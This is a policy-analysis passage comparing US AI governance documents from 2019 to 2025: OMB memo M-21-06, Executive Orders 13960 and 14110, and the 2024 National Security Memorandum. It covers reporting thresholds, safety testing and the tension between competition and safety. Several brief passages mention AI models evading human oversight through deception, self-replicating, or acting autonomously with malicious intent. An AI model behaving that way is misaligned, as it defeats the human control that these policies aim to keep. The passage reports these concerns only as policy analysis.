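The revision gave more space to both leadership and risk. Vought's Office of Management and Budget gave regulators a new reason to hold back and, a page later, a longer list of harms to consider. It also added that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete. Because the revision strengthened both themes, it is hard to place on a single scale from safety to dominance.

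Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* gave the final version a mixed review. It praised the decision to regulate by sector and to reserve the strongest protections for the riskiest systems. But it objected that the guidance emphasized the promise of innovation without a comparable account of harm, and that agencies would have to work through the ten principles like a checklist before making any rule.

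The memorandum's wording supports the broader complaint better than the one about the checklist. Vought told agencies to consider new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary "in light of the foregoing section", which covers innovation and growth. The ten principles come after that section and apply to voluntary measures as well as to regulation. So the main obstacle to a new rule was its possible harm to innovation, while agencies were to consider fairness and transparency when designing whatever they did next.

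### Executive Order 13960: stricter rules for the government itself

On 3 December 2020 Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which covers the AI that agencies build, buy and use. The order does not mention rivals, and its nine principles require that AI be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable.

In Executive Order 13960, Trump asked more of agencies than Vought had asked of companies two weeks earlier. Under Vought's memo, M-21-06, regulators could tolerate many private uses of AI if the expected benefits at least equaled the expected harm. Under the order, agencies were to seek uses of AI for themselves where the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks" and where they could assess and manage those risks. They also had to be able to shut down systems that didn't perform as intended.

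To back this up, the order required each agency to list its AI uses, check them against the principles, and write a plan to fix or retire any that fell short. The maximum times for each step add up to 540 days, or until late May 2022. The last step was less binding than the others, since agencies had only to "strive" to carry out their plans within existing resources.

Most of that work, like the agency plans due under M-21-06 in May 2021, fell to the Biden administration. Congress later required OMB to consider the principles when writing guidance on agencies' use of AI, in a provision that CustomsMobile reproduces.

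The order's exemptions are wide. Trump excluded the Defense Department and agencies that belong wholly to the intelligence community. In other departments, he excluded AI that forms any part of a defense or national security system, and he let each agency decide whether a system qualified. He told agencies to follow other principles for that work, such as those the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had adopted earlier in 2020. Because of these exemptions, the order's omission of weapons is weak evidence of what Trump thought about them.

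### What "risk" meant

In all three documents, the risks that get the most attention are invasions of privacy, discrimination, and systems that make mistakes or that nobody can explain. Officials repeatedly argued that if AI treats people badly, the public will distrust it, and companies and agencies will find it harder to use. Vought wrote in M-21-06 that the adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust". Trump used almost the same words in the December order and concluded that agencies "must therefore" use AI in ways that foster trust and protect civil rights. The White House's announcement of that order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also presents it as guidance for adopting AI and winning public trust.

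Officials may have valued privacy for its own sake, and not only because distrust was bad for business. Anyone who wanted privacy protections in an order about leadership had good reason to argue that they would speed adoption, whatever their motive. The requirement to fix or retire faulty systems also goes beyond public relations. But the argument about adoption affected which risks were considered worth discussing. It applies much better to harms that people notice and resent, such as a biased hiring tool, than to a rare disaster that has not yet happened.

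M-21-06 discusses misuse in general terms. It asks regulators to consider "malicious deployment and use" of AI, including its use against the companies they oversee, which would cover an AI-assisted break-in at a bank. None of the three documents mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or suggests that AI could help someone cause mass casualties. Under the coding rules, M-21-06 therefore has a few units coded as misuse and none as catastrophic risk.

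Two passages partly fit the definition of loss of control, but both belong under reliability because they meet only half of it. In an appendix to M-21-06, Vought's office warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". The appendix compares this problem with the familiar risks of delegating decisions to people, and the consequences it lists include damage to privacy, civil rights and safety. It never suggests that people might be unable to stop the system, though a modern reader may take the passage for a warning about runaway AI. The other passage is the December order's provision for switching off systems that stray from their intended use.

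*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), a guide to federal research priorities from the National Science and Technology Council, discusses systems that might one day rewrite their own software ("recursive self-improvement"). It recommends research on confining such systems during testing and keeping their behavior consistent with their designers' goals. The passage lies outside the sections marked as new in 2019, so it probably dates from the Obama administration's 2016 plan, which the update largely preserved, according to MeriTalk (2019). The new material is less dramatic, but it calls for AI "containment" methods that can keep pace with AI's capabilities.

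AI systems of the time gave officials little reason to treat this as urgent. The fact sheet for the 2019 order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave self-driving cars, industrial robots and disease diagnosis as examples of the industries of the future. Trump's December 2020 order listed agencies' existing uses of AI, including detecting fraud, modeling the weather and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. The 2019 research plan still described accented speech and noisy rooms as too difficult for language systems, though that passage may also be left over from 2016. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, introduced in 2020, could write fluent paragraphs on many subjects, but the company did not release ChatGPT until 2022.

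A sentence that OMB deleted from its January 2020 draft memorandum helps explain why the documents contain almost nothing about loss of control. In it, the office described AI that matches or surpasses people across many fields, or that improves its own intelligence, as "more theoretical" and outside the memorandum's scope. Officials had heard of the danger and set it aside as a problem for later, rather than weighing it against American leadership and deciding that leadership mattered more.

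## The October 2023 order: safety testing and reporting

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Officials had set aside highly capable AI in early 2020, but Biden took it seriously enough to require developers to tell the government how they trained, protected and tested their largest models. The order also covers visas, tenant screening, veterans' health care and robocalls, so it can support several accounts of his top priority.

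### Eight policy areas

Biden listed eight principles in section 2 of the order, which the Federal Register prints in full. Sections 4 to 11 turn them into instructions, in the same sequence. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted the requirements in each section. The examples in the last column come from the order.

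| Section | Policy area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | 27 | Commerce must make developers of the largest models report to it |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | 21 | The National Science Foundation must start a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data |
| 6 | Worker support | 4 | Labor must publish advice for employers on reducing harm to employees |
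| 7 | AI bias and civil rights | 9 | Justice must report on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons |
| 8 | Consumer protection | 9 | Health and Human Services must help hospitals record clinical errors that AI causes |
| 9 | Privacy | 6 | OMB must identify the personal data that agencies buy from brokers |
| 10 | Federal use of AI | 29 | Large agencies must each appoint a chief AI officer |
| 11 | International leadership | 6 | Commerce must plan how to promote AI standards abroad |

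The tally comes to 111 requirements. Safety comes first in the order, but its 27 requirements are fewer than the 29 on the government's own use of AI. That difference means little, because 15 of the 29 concern hiring and training staff, including a review of the job description for civil engineers. The four sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy have 28 requirements between them. By this measure, Biden gave about as much attention to the everyday harms of AI as to its dangers to national security.

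The 27 safety requirements range from the reporting duty for AI companies to an instruction to *consider* changing federal purchasing rules on labeling AI-made content. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) ranks the eight areas by the same counts, which can support little more than what the paper calls "a loose sense of priorities".

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives a different total, 150 requirements. Harris and Jaikaran counted only requirements with a definite product, such as a report or a new program, so their count of 21 for innovation and competition omits Biden's instructions to agencies on competition between companies. The Stanford page lists safety as the longest section in its text, but innovation and federal use in a chart caption.

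Stanford researchers counted deadlines for 72% of all the requirements in Biden's order and for 90% of those in the safety section. The same researchers had found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies carried out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them, or at least that outsiders could confirm more often that the tasks were done. The deadlines are therefore fairly good evidence that the White House wanted the safety work done quickly.

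### What the order meant by a dangerous model

The strictest provisions of Biden's order apply to "dual-use foundation models". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. "Dual-use" means that the model could serve harmful purposes as well as ordinary ones. The full term covers much the same systems as *frontier model*, the usual name for a general-purpose model near the best performance of its time.

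To fit the definition, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It must work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
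- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas would still qualify if it could explain it well without its safeguards. The rule makes sense for models whose weights anyone can download, since Biden noted elsewhere in the order that users may remove the safeguards from such models.

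The third example comes closer to describing loss of control than any earlier document in this comparison. It could describe a model that behaves well while its developers are testing it and differently afterwards, but the wording is loose and could also cover a person who uses AI to hide something from a regulator. A later passage makes the first reading more likely, because in it Biden asked companies for the results of any tests for "self-replication or propagation", which would include a model copying itself to other computers.

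Those two short passages are nearly all the 36-page order says about loss of control. Biden made it part of the definition of a dangerous model and asked companies what they had found, but he did not create a research program specifically to prevent it. A coder should record that the order mentions the danger but requires little action on it.

### The reporting duty, step by step

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents influence American industry for national defense. The law allows the president to demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can meet defense needs. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using that power on AI developers.

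A company can't know before training a model whether the result will be able to help design a weapon. Biden therefore told Commerce to use computing power as a stand-in until it had worked out its own technical conditions. Reporting would apply to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
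- any computing cluster in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI

A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because no cluster keeps up its maximum speed.

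Biden did not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that a specialized model of DNA or proteins needs much less computing power than a general chatbot but might still help someone design a pathogen.

Developers above the thresholds had to report three things, and keep reporting them:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
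- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those from theft
- how the model performed in *red-team* tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm, and what the company had done to make it safer

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on those tests, but reporting was due to start six months before that deadline. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws and ways to exploit them, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to report only the clusters' existence, location and computing power.

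Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would then have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The bureau also proposed raising the connection-speed threshold for reporting clusters to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

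The bureau gave economic as well as safety reasons for the rule. Officials wrote that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would need these models to stay internationally competitive, so the government had to know who was building them and whether it should "stimulate development". It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment and whether enemies could steal or misuse them.

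The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation that the rule supports defense production is weak evidence of what Biden wanted, because the bureau was relying on the Defense Production Act and had to make that connection. Still, the order's strongest safety provision needs two codes, one for the action it requires (reporting on safety tests) and one for its official purpose, which is partly to strengthen the defense industry.

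### Weapons and cyberattacks

Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, absent from Trump's first-term documents, appear throughout the safety section of Biden's order. Biological weapons get the most attention.

Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help someone develop or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to recommend how to oversee models that could. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, on how AI could raise or reduce biological risks. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model's answers could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and guardrails to reduce the danger.

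The most concrete of these measures concerns companies that make DNA to order. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still need the physical material, and might try to buy it. Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and checking the customers who place them. He only encouraged sellers to follow it, but he told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from sellers who did. A company that refused to screen would therefore risk losing every federally funded laboratory as a customer. Homeland Security would then stress-test the screening.

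Biden also told agencies to review the datasets they hold for material that could help someone build a weapon, for example by training a model on it. He kept the 2019 order's aim of opening up government data and added this review as a security check.

The order also called for using AI to defend against cyberattacks. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security each had to run a trial in which AI would look for flaws in government software and help fix them. Agencies responsible for power, water, finance and other critical infrastructure had to assess every year how AI might make those systems easier to attack or more likely to fail.

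Under a separate emergency law, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. This is one of the few provisions aimed mainly at foreigners, but Biden did not name China here or anywhere else in the order.

Most of these provisions have a deadline and a responsible official, which puts them in the strongest class of command. They mostly require studies, guidelines and tests, as one would expect of officials who did not yet understand the danger well.

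### Competition, talent and leadership

"Competition" in section 5 mostly means competition between companies, not countries. Biden told agencies to stop unlawful collusion and to keep large firms from using their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against smaller rivals. He encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules for the same purpose. He used "dominant" twice in the order, both times about companies that might hold back competitors.

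The immigration provisions have more to do with rivalry between countries. Biden wrote that he wanted the world's AI talent to come "not just to study, but to stay", so that future companies and technologies would be American. He told the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI workers and students, and to clarify the immigration routes for leading researchers and startup founders. The State Department also had to set up a program to find top AI talent overseas, and Homeland Security had to publish a multilingual guide to the immigration options.

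Several other instructions encourage the development and use of AI:

- The National Science Foundation had to establish at least four new AI research institutes, on top of 25 that already had funding.
- The Energy Department had to expand training for scientists, with a goal of 500 new researchers by 2025.
- Biden discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and told them to limit particular services according to risk.

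The last of Biden's eight principles was American leadership, which he wrote "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". It also meant pioneering the safeguards that responsible use requires and promoting them abroad. He offered to work on AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". Trump's first-term documents had presented public trust as a way to get AI adopted. Biden went further by making safeguards an area in which America should lead.

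The order's promise to spread safety standards is hard to code because it doesn't obviously count as leadership under the coding rules. If a coder accepts Biden's broader meaning of the word, the order will score higher on leadership without being any more competitive. It is better to code the promise as risk reduction and note that Biden called it leadership. The order contains no language about an AI race, although Biden did write that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead".

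Biden came closest to ranking risk against dominance in the order's first principle, where he promised to address the risks of AI "without unduly reducing its benefits". Neither Biden nor Trump's officials, who used the same word in the 2025 Action Plan, defined "unduly", so the word doesn't show which president would have accepted more caution.

### The dispute over the burden

Republicans called the order "dangerous" in their 2024 platform and promised to repeal it. *One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (Wang, 2024) reviews the arguments on both sides, beginning with whether Biden misused the Defense Production Act. At a House hearing in March 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, testified that Biden had turned a law "meant to encourage production into an expansive regulatory edict". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the law does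 not let a president "micromanage industries on an 'ongoing' basis".

Chilson's point is stronger, since quarterly reporting with no end date looks more like regulation than an industry study. But presidents of both parties have stretched the Defense Production Act. Barack Obama used it for energy policy in 2012 and Donald Trump used it to keep up the meat supply in 2020, and each time the other party complained.

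In the order, Biden required companies to report test results and told NIST to write guidelines for testing, but he did not require the companies to hand their models over to government testers. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the same hearing that the order made developers submit to "government-run" red-teaming, but the text doesn't support that claim.

The more serious objection was that the reporting requirements would lead to further regulation. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" that would help competitors such as China. According to the Cato Institute, Trump later gave similar reasons for revoking the order, saying it was too regulatory and slowed American companies in a global race.

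Critics could point to several passages about future rules:

- NIST had written a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Biden told Homeland Security to work it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then told agencies to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof".
- Homeland Security's report on weapons had to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing how developers train, release and use dangerous models.
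- Commerce had to recommend policies, including regulation, for powerful models with downloadable weights. Biden acknowledged that such models had "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as serious security risks.

The first of these is the critics' best evidence, because Biden had already decided that some voluntary guidance should become compulsory. In the other two, he asked officials for advice, and they could have advised against new rules.

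Defenders could reply that the order did not create a license for AI. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the order did not let Commerce block a release because of poor test results. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying mainly to government, not to the private sector. According to Wang, analysts at the Atlantic Council and the Center for Strategic and International Studies welcomed the order as encouraging responsible innovation.

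The European Union's AI Act required more of developers of the largest models than Biden's order did. Its extra rules for the most powerful general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers must register those models and meet a long list of safety and security requirements. Chun and colleagues report that the European law leaves low-risk AI unregulated, so they oversimplify when they call the American approach permissive and the European one preventive, with activities prohibited unless the law allows them.

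The bureau's estimates also suggest a light burden. In September 2024 it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-funded technology firms, and that the rule would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of work for one person. The estimate covers the time spent answering the government's questions, but not any testing or security work a company might do because it expected them.

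Few if any models then in use reached the 10²⁶ threshold. Researchers cited by Harris and Jaikaran estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, fell just short of it. The rule therefore applied mainly to the next generation of models, and it would have covered more companies as training runs got bigger. The bureau expected this increase and thought it might update the thresholds to limit it.

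Some critics, including the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the computing-power thresholds themselves (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model with the right training may be more dangerous than a large one.

The order's defenders have the better case about what it required of companies, but its critics are more persuasive about what it would have led to, at least for critical infrastructure. The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Trump revoked the order two months later. Both sides were therefore arguing mostly about rules companies had not yet had to follow.

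## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and the January 2025 infrastructure order

Biden's 2023 order called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, and he signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called NSM-25, mostly concerns frontier models. Its full title adds the aims of using AI for national security and fostering the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI. Some analysts treat the memorandum as a plan for beating China and others as a safety policy, and long passages support each reading.

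### The three objectives

The 2024 memorandum's first objective is that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". To achieve it, Biden wanted the country to attract the best researchers and host the most advanced computing facilities. In the same paragraph, he told the government to give developers safety guidance and assess the risks of their systems. A researcher classifying the memorandum's objectives would have to count this one as both leadership and risk reduction.

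The second objective is to use powerful AI for national security, "with appropriate safeguards". Much of this part is about hiring and purchasing. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI and 210 days to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules, partly so that companies new to government contracts could compete. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the think tank CSIS, credits the White House with picking the right problems but notes that agencies have tried and failed to fix them before.

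The third objective is a stable international framework for governing AI, built with allies and partners. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting AI norms abroad, including advice on dealing with competitors. As in 2023, Biden defined leadership broadly, writing that success would depend on the "preeminence" of American technology and on American leadership in developing global norms. Geoffrey Gertz, who helped annotate the memorandum for CNAS, welcomed this but warned that American limits on chip exports had made several countries fear that Washington would decide alone who gets advanced AI.

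Short summaries tend to leave out the safety half of the first objective. In a speech presenting the memorandum on the day of its release, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the objective "securing American leadership in AI" (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). CSIS calls it maintaining leadership in "advanced AI systems". Anyone who classified the objective from these summaries instead of the memorandum would record only leadership.

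### How a lead was supposed to make AI safer

Biden argued that an American lead would make AI safer. In section 3 he wrote that American leadership enables "like-minded entities to collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents" and to stop the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism. The reasoning seems to be that countries with the best systems can decide how to test them and what safeguards to build in, and that other countries will then adopt those systems and their safeguards. He warned that losing the lead would erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide.

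Biden also argued that safety would protect the US lead in AI. The United States had historically developed the tests and standards that made people willing to adopt new technologies, and he called testing essential "to preserving United States AI leadership". Trump's first-term documents had given public trust much the same role.

The first argument assumes that the leading countries would use their advantage to reduce risks rather than to move faster still, and that competitors would not respond by cutting corners. He did not defend either assumption. The memorandum does not discuss whether American efforts to stay ahead could push other countries to take more risks.

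Because the two goals support each other in this account, Biden rarely had to say which should take priority. A safety test that delayed an important model by six months would put them in conflict, and the memorandum has no rule for that case.

### Talent, computing power and espionage

Section 3 gives instructions for meeting the first objective, starting with skilled workers. Biden made it a "national security priority" to help highly skilled foreigners in AI enter and work in the United States. The Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract them and bring them in quickly.

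Biden wrote that the country must keep building the most advanced AI chips and data centers "to retain its lead". He told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centers, power lines and clean power plants. CSIS points out that "coordinate" is a weak verb, and that Biden had little choice because Congress controls the budget and state and local governments many of the permits. He also required the National Science Foundation to keep sharing computing power with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers.

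On espionage, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI advances for their own national security purposes. He listed research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking as methods that competitors had used before. Intelligence officials had to review whether their priorities covered these threats. Sullivan said this would make protecting the AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority, with more money and staff.

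Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider whether a deal would expose "critical technical artifacts". The main example is a model's weights. A spy who copied them would have the model's abilities without paying to train it. Biden said he wanted to protect American AI from foreign spies to "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities", so the coding rules place this passage under leadership.

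### Testing by AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department

Biden assigned most of the testing to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office within NIST that the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. AISI became the government's main point of contact for AI developers. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter".

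AISI would lead unclassified tests, and other agencies would run the classified ones. The National Security Agency (NSA) would test whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would cover nuclear and radiological risks. Classified testing is useful because checking whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may require comparing its answers with secret designs.

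These are the main deadlines in section 3, counted from the day Biden signed the memorandum:

| Subject | Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Explore faster visas for applicants in sensitive technologies | National security adviser | 22 January 2025 |
| Talent | Analyze the AI job market at home and abroad | Council of Economic Advisers | 22 April 2025 |
| Computing power | Start a trial of frontier-scale AI work that draws on separate AI and data sources | Energy Department | 22 April 2025 |
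| Espionage | Review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI | National Security Council staff and Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
| Espionage | List likely ways for foreigners to disrupt the AI supply chain | Director of National Intelligence | 22 April 2025 |
| Testing | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests on cyberattacks | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Testing | Seek to build the capacity for rapid tests on nuclear risks | Energy Department | 21 February 2025 |
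| Testing | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | AISI | 22 April 2025 |
| Testing | Advise developers on how to test models and manage risks | AISI | 22 April 2025 |
| Testing | Plan classified tests on chemical and biological threats | Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI | 22 May 2025 |
| Testing | Report findings to the president | AISI | 21 July 2025, then yearly |

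Biden wanted AISI to check whether the two frontier models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. The last two checks come close to covering loss of control, although a person could also start such a system deliberately. Biden also told testers to consider privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate.

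The Energy Department received unusually specific instructions. It had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model, and to test the model both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, with changes that could improve its performance. Testing modified versions is sensible because further training could give a model much more information about weapons than it had at release.

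All of this testing was voluntary for the companies. If AISI found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it could not delay the release. When a reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' safety commitments binding, the official said that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments. Companies still had to report test results under the 2023 order while it remained in force.

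The arrangement still had some industry support. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the institute examine models before release, according to Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, in the CSIS transcript *International AI Policy* (2024). He said company staff welcomed government expertise in subjects they knew little about, such as biology. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that the 2023 order had included many one-time reports, while the memorandum directed the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" for testing.

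The earliest section 3 deadline fell two days after Biden left office. CSIS had warned in 2024 that a new president would be in charge when many of the tasks came due, whoever won the election. The deadlines are evidence of what Biden's officials considered urgent, but those officials knew that others would have to do most of the work.

### The companion framework

On the same day, the White House published a framework on how agencies may use AI in national security systems. Trump's December 2020 order had left most such systems to other rules. The new framework, which AGORA reproduces, lists nine prohibited uses. For example, agencies may not use AI to:

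- track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- remove a human from actions critical to the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Several of the bans are narrower than they appear. One forbids using AI to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech, which was already illegal. Another prohibits inferring a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, so an agency could still do it by combining a face scan with other records. The nuclear ban is firmer. CSIS thinks American officials probably raised the subject with China at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

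A second list covers "high-impact" uses, which agencies may pursue if they take precautions. These include tracking people in real time by their biometrics, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and working with chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could accidentally become weapons. They also include operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code or spread without human oversight. The precautions for this software guard against unintended behavior by the government's own cyberweapons. For autonomous weapons, the framework refers agencies to an existing Defense Department directive.

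From April 2025, an agency had to assess the risks of each high-impact use, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor the results. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks", the agency was not supposed to use the system. This is the clearest instruction in either document to put safety ahead of adoption.

An agency's chief AI officer could, however, waive a precaution for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the precaution would make other risks worse, cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security" or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground is broad, since officials with an urgent mission may find almost any delay unacceptable. But the officer had to justify each waiver in writing, report it to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three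 days, and review it every year. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers. Officers could waive only the precautions, not the bans on prohibited uses.

An essential operation could therefore go ahead despite a precaution that got in its way, provided that a senior official took responsibility. Officials did not see the restrictions as an obstacle. On the press call, one argued that unclear rules reduce experimentation because staff do not know what they are allowed to do. CSIS agrees that clear rules reassure employees who worry about breaking regulations they have never heard of.

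### The competitors and the classified annex

The public text of the memorandum never names China. In the complete copy in AGORA, the word "competitors" appears six times, always referring to foreign rivals. "Dominant" appears once, in a definition, where it describes the usual technical approach in the AI industry.

The memorandum doesn't explicitly mention a race, but Biden wrote that the country had benefited from a "head start" and that competitors were "working hard to catch up". This is a borderline case under the coding rules because the image comes from racing, but the passage doesn't say that anyone will win. A coder could count it either way and should report the choice.

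Officials were more open on the press call, where they named China as a rival that might surprise the United States militarily. One official said that "we must out-compete our adversaries" and that the classified annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". The memorandum says the annex covers sensitive issues, including countering adversaries' use of AI. Biden also required agencies to report on the tasks the annex assigns them.

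The public can't know how many of those tasks there are, which countries they concern, or how important they are compared with the published ones. The annex very probably makes the whole package more focused on competition than its public part, but assuming that everything in the annex is about rivalry would be a guess.

### Sullivan's speech

Sullivan spoke to rising military and intelligence leaders at the National Defense University in Washington. He said that experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would improve, and that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities. Private companies led AI development, so officials could not steer it as they had steered nuclear physics or space travel.

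Sullivan mainly stressed urgency. He said the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that rivals could overtake the country by putting AI to use faster, even if American models were better. He compared this to losing a game with the best team because it never left the bench. Paul Scharre of CNAS made the same point with rough numbers. If the best American labs are only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the Pentagon is five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, he argued, the lead "doesn't amount to much".

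Sullivan named China repeatedly. He complained that Congress had not funded the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year, and he closed by promising that "we will win the competition for the 21st century". Under the coding rules, this is race language, and it goes further than the memorandum he was presenting.

He also argued that safety "will actually enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. He cited the early railroads, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. Buchanan used the same comparison six weeks later to defend the administration's approach, which he described as non-regulatory. The history does not fit that approach very well, since Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on American railroads in 1893.

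The argument is convincing for some precautions, since an intelligence analyst will probably use an AI tool more readily if someone has measured how often it makes mistakes. It is less convincing for tests of dangerous abilities, because a test that could never delay a model would be a weak safeguard. Sullivan did not say what should happen if a test found a serious danger in a model the military urgently wanted.

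### A competition document or a safety document?

CSIS argues that most of the memorandum describes how the United States means to outcompete China, although the text never names China. Scharre wrote in his notes for CNAS that much of the text concerned the risk of falling behind and the need for faster adoption. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Biden's economic adviser said the memorandum established that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security (Brainard, 2024). News coverage such as The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* also presented the memorandum as an effort to preserve an advantage over China and other countries.

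The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* describes a strategy for using AI in national security "while prioritizing its safety, security, and trustworthiness". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS highlighted the phrase "responsible application", which he read as a commitment to lead in a way consistent with democratic values and the laws of war.

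The deadlines support the safety reading more than these general descriptions do. Section 3 has 19 tasks with deadlines counted from the signing, and 13 of them are in the part on managing risks. Talent and computing power have four between them, and espionage has two. The count gives a visa review the same weight as a new nuclear testing program, and it omits standing orders without a date, such as the one on attracting foreign experts. Even with these limits, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety was a token concern.

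Competition better explains why Biden issued the memorandum. He said the matter was urgent because of the danger of "losing ground to strategic competitors", and his officials repeated this to the press and the military. But competition alone doesn't explain how much safety work agencies were given. Biden's officials seem to have believed that testing was part of staying ahead, so they had little reason to choose between safety and competition. Buchanan rejected a suggestion that the memorandum and the 2023 order read like the work of different administrations, saying that the same people wrote both and that "you can go faster when you go safer".

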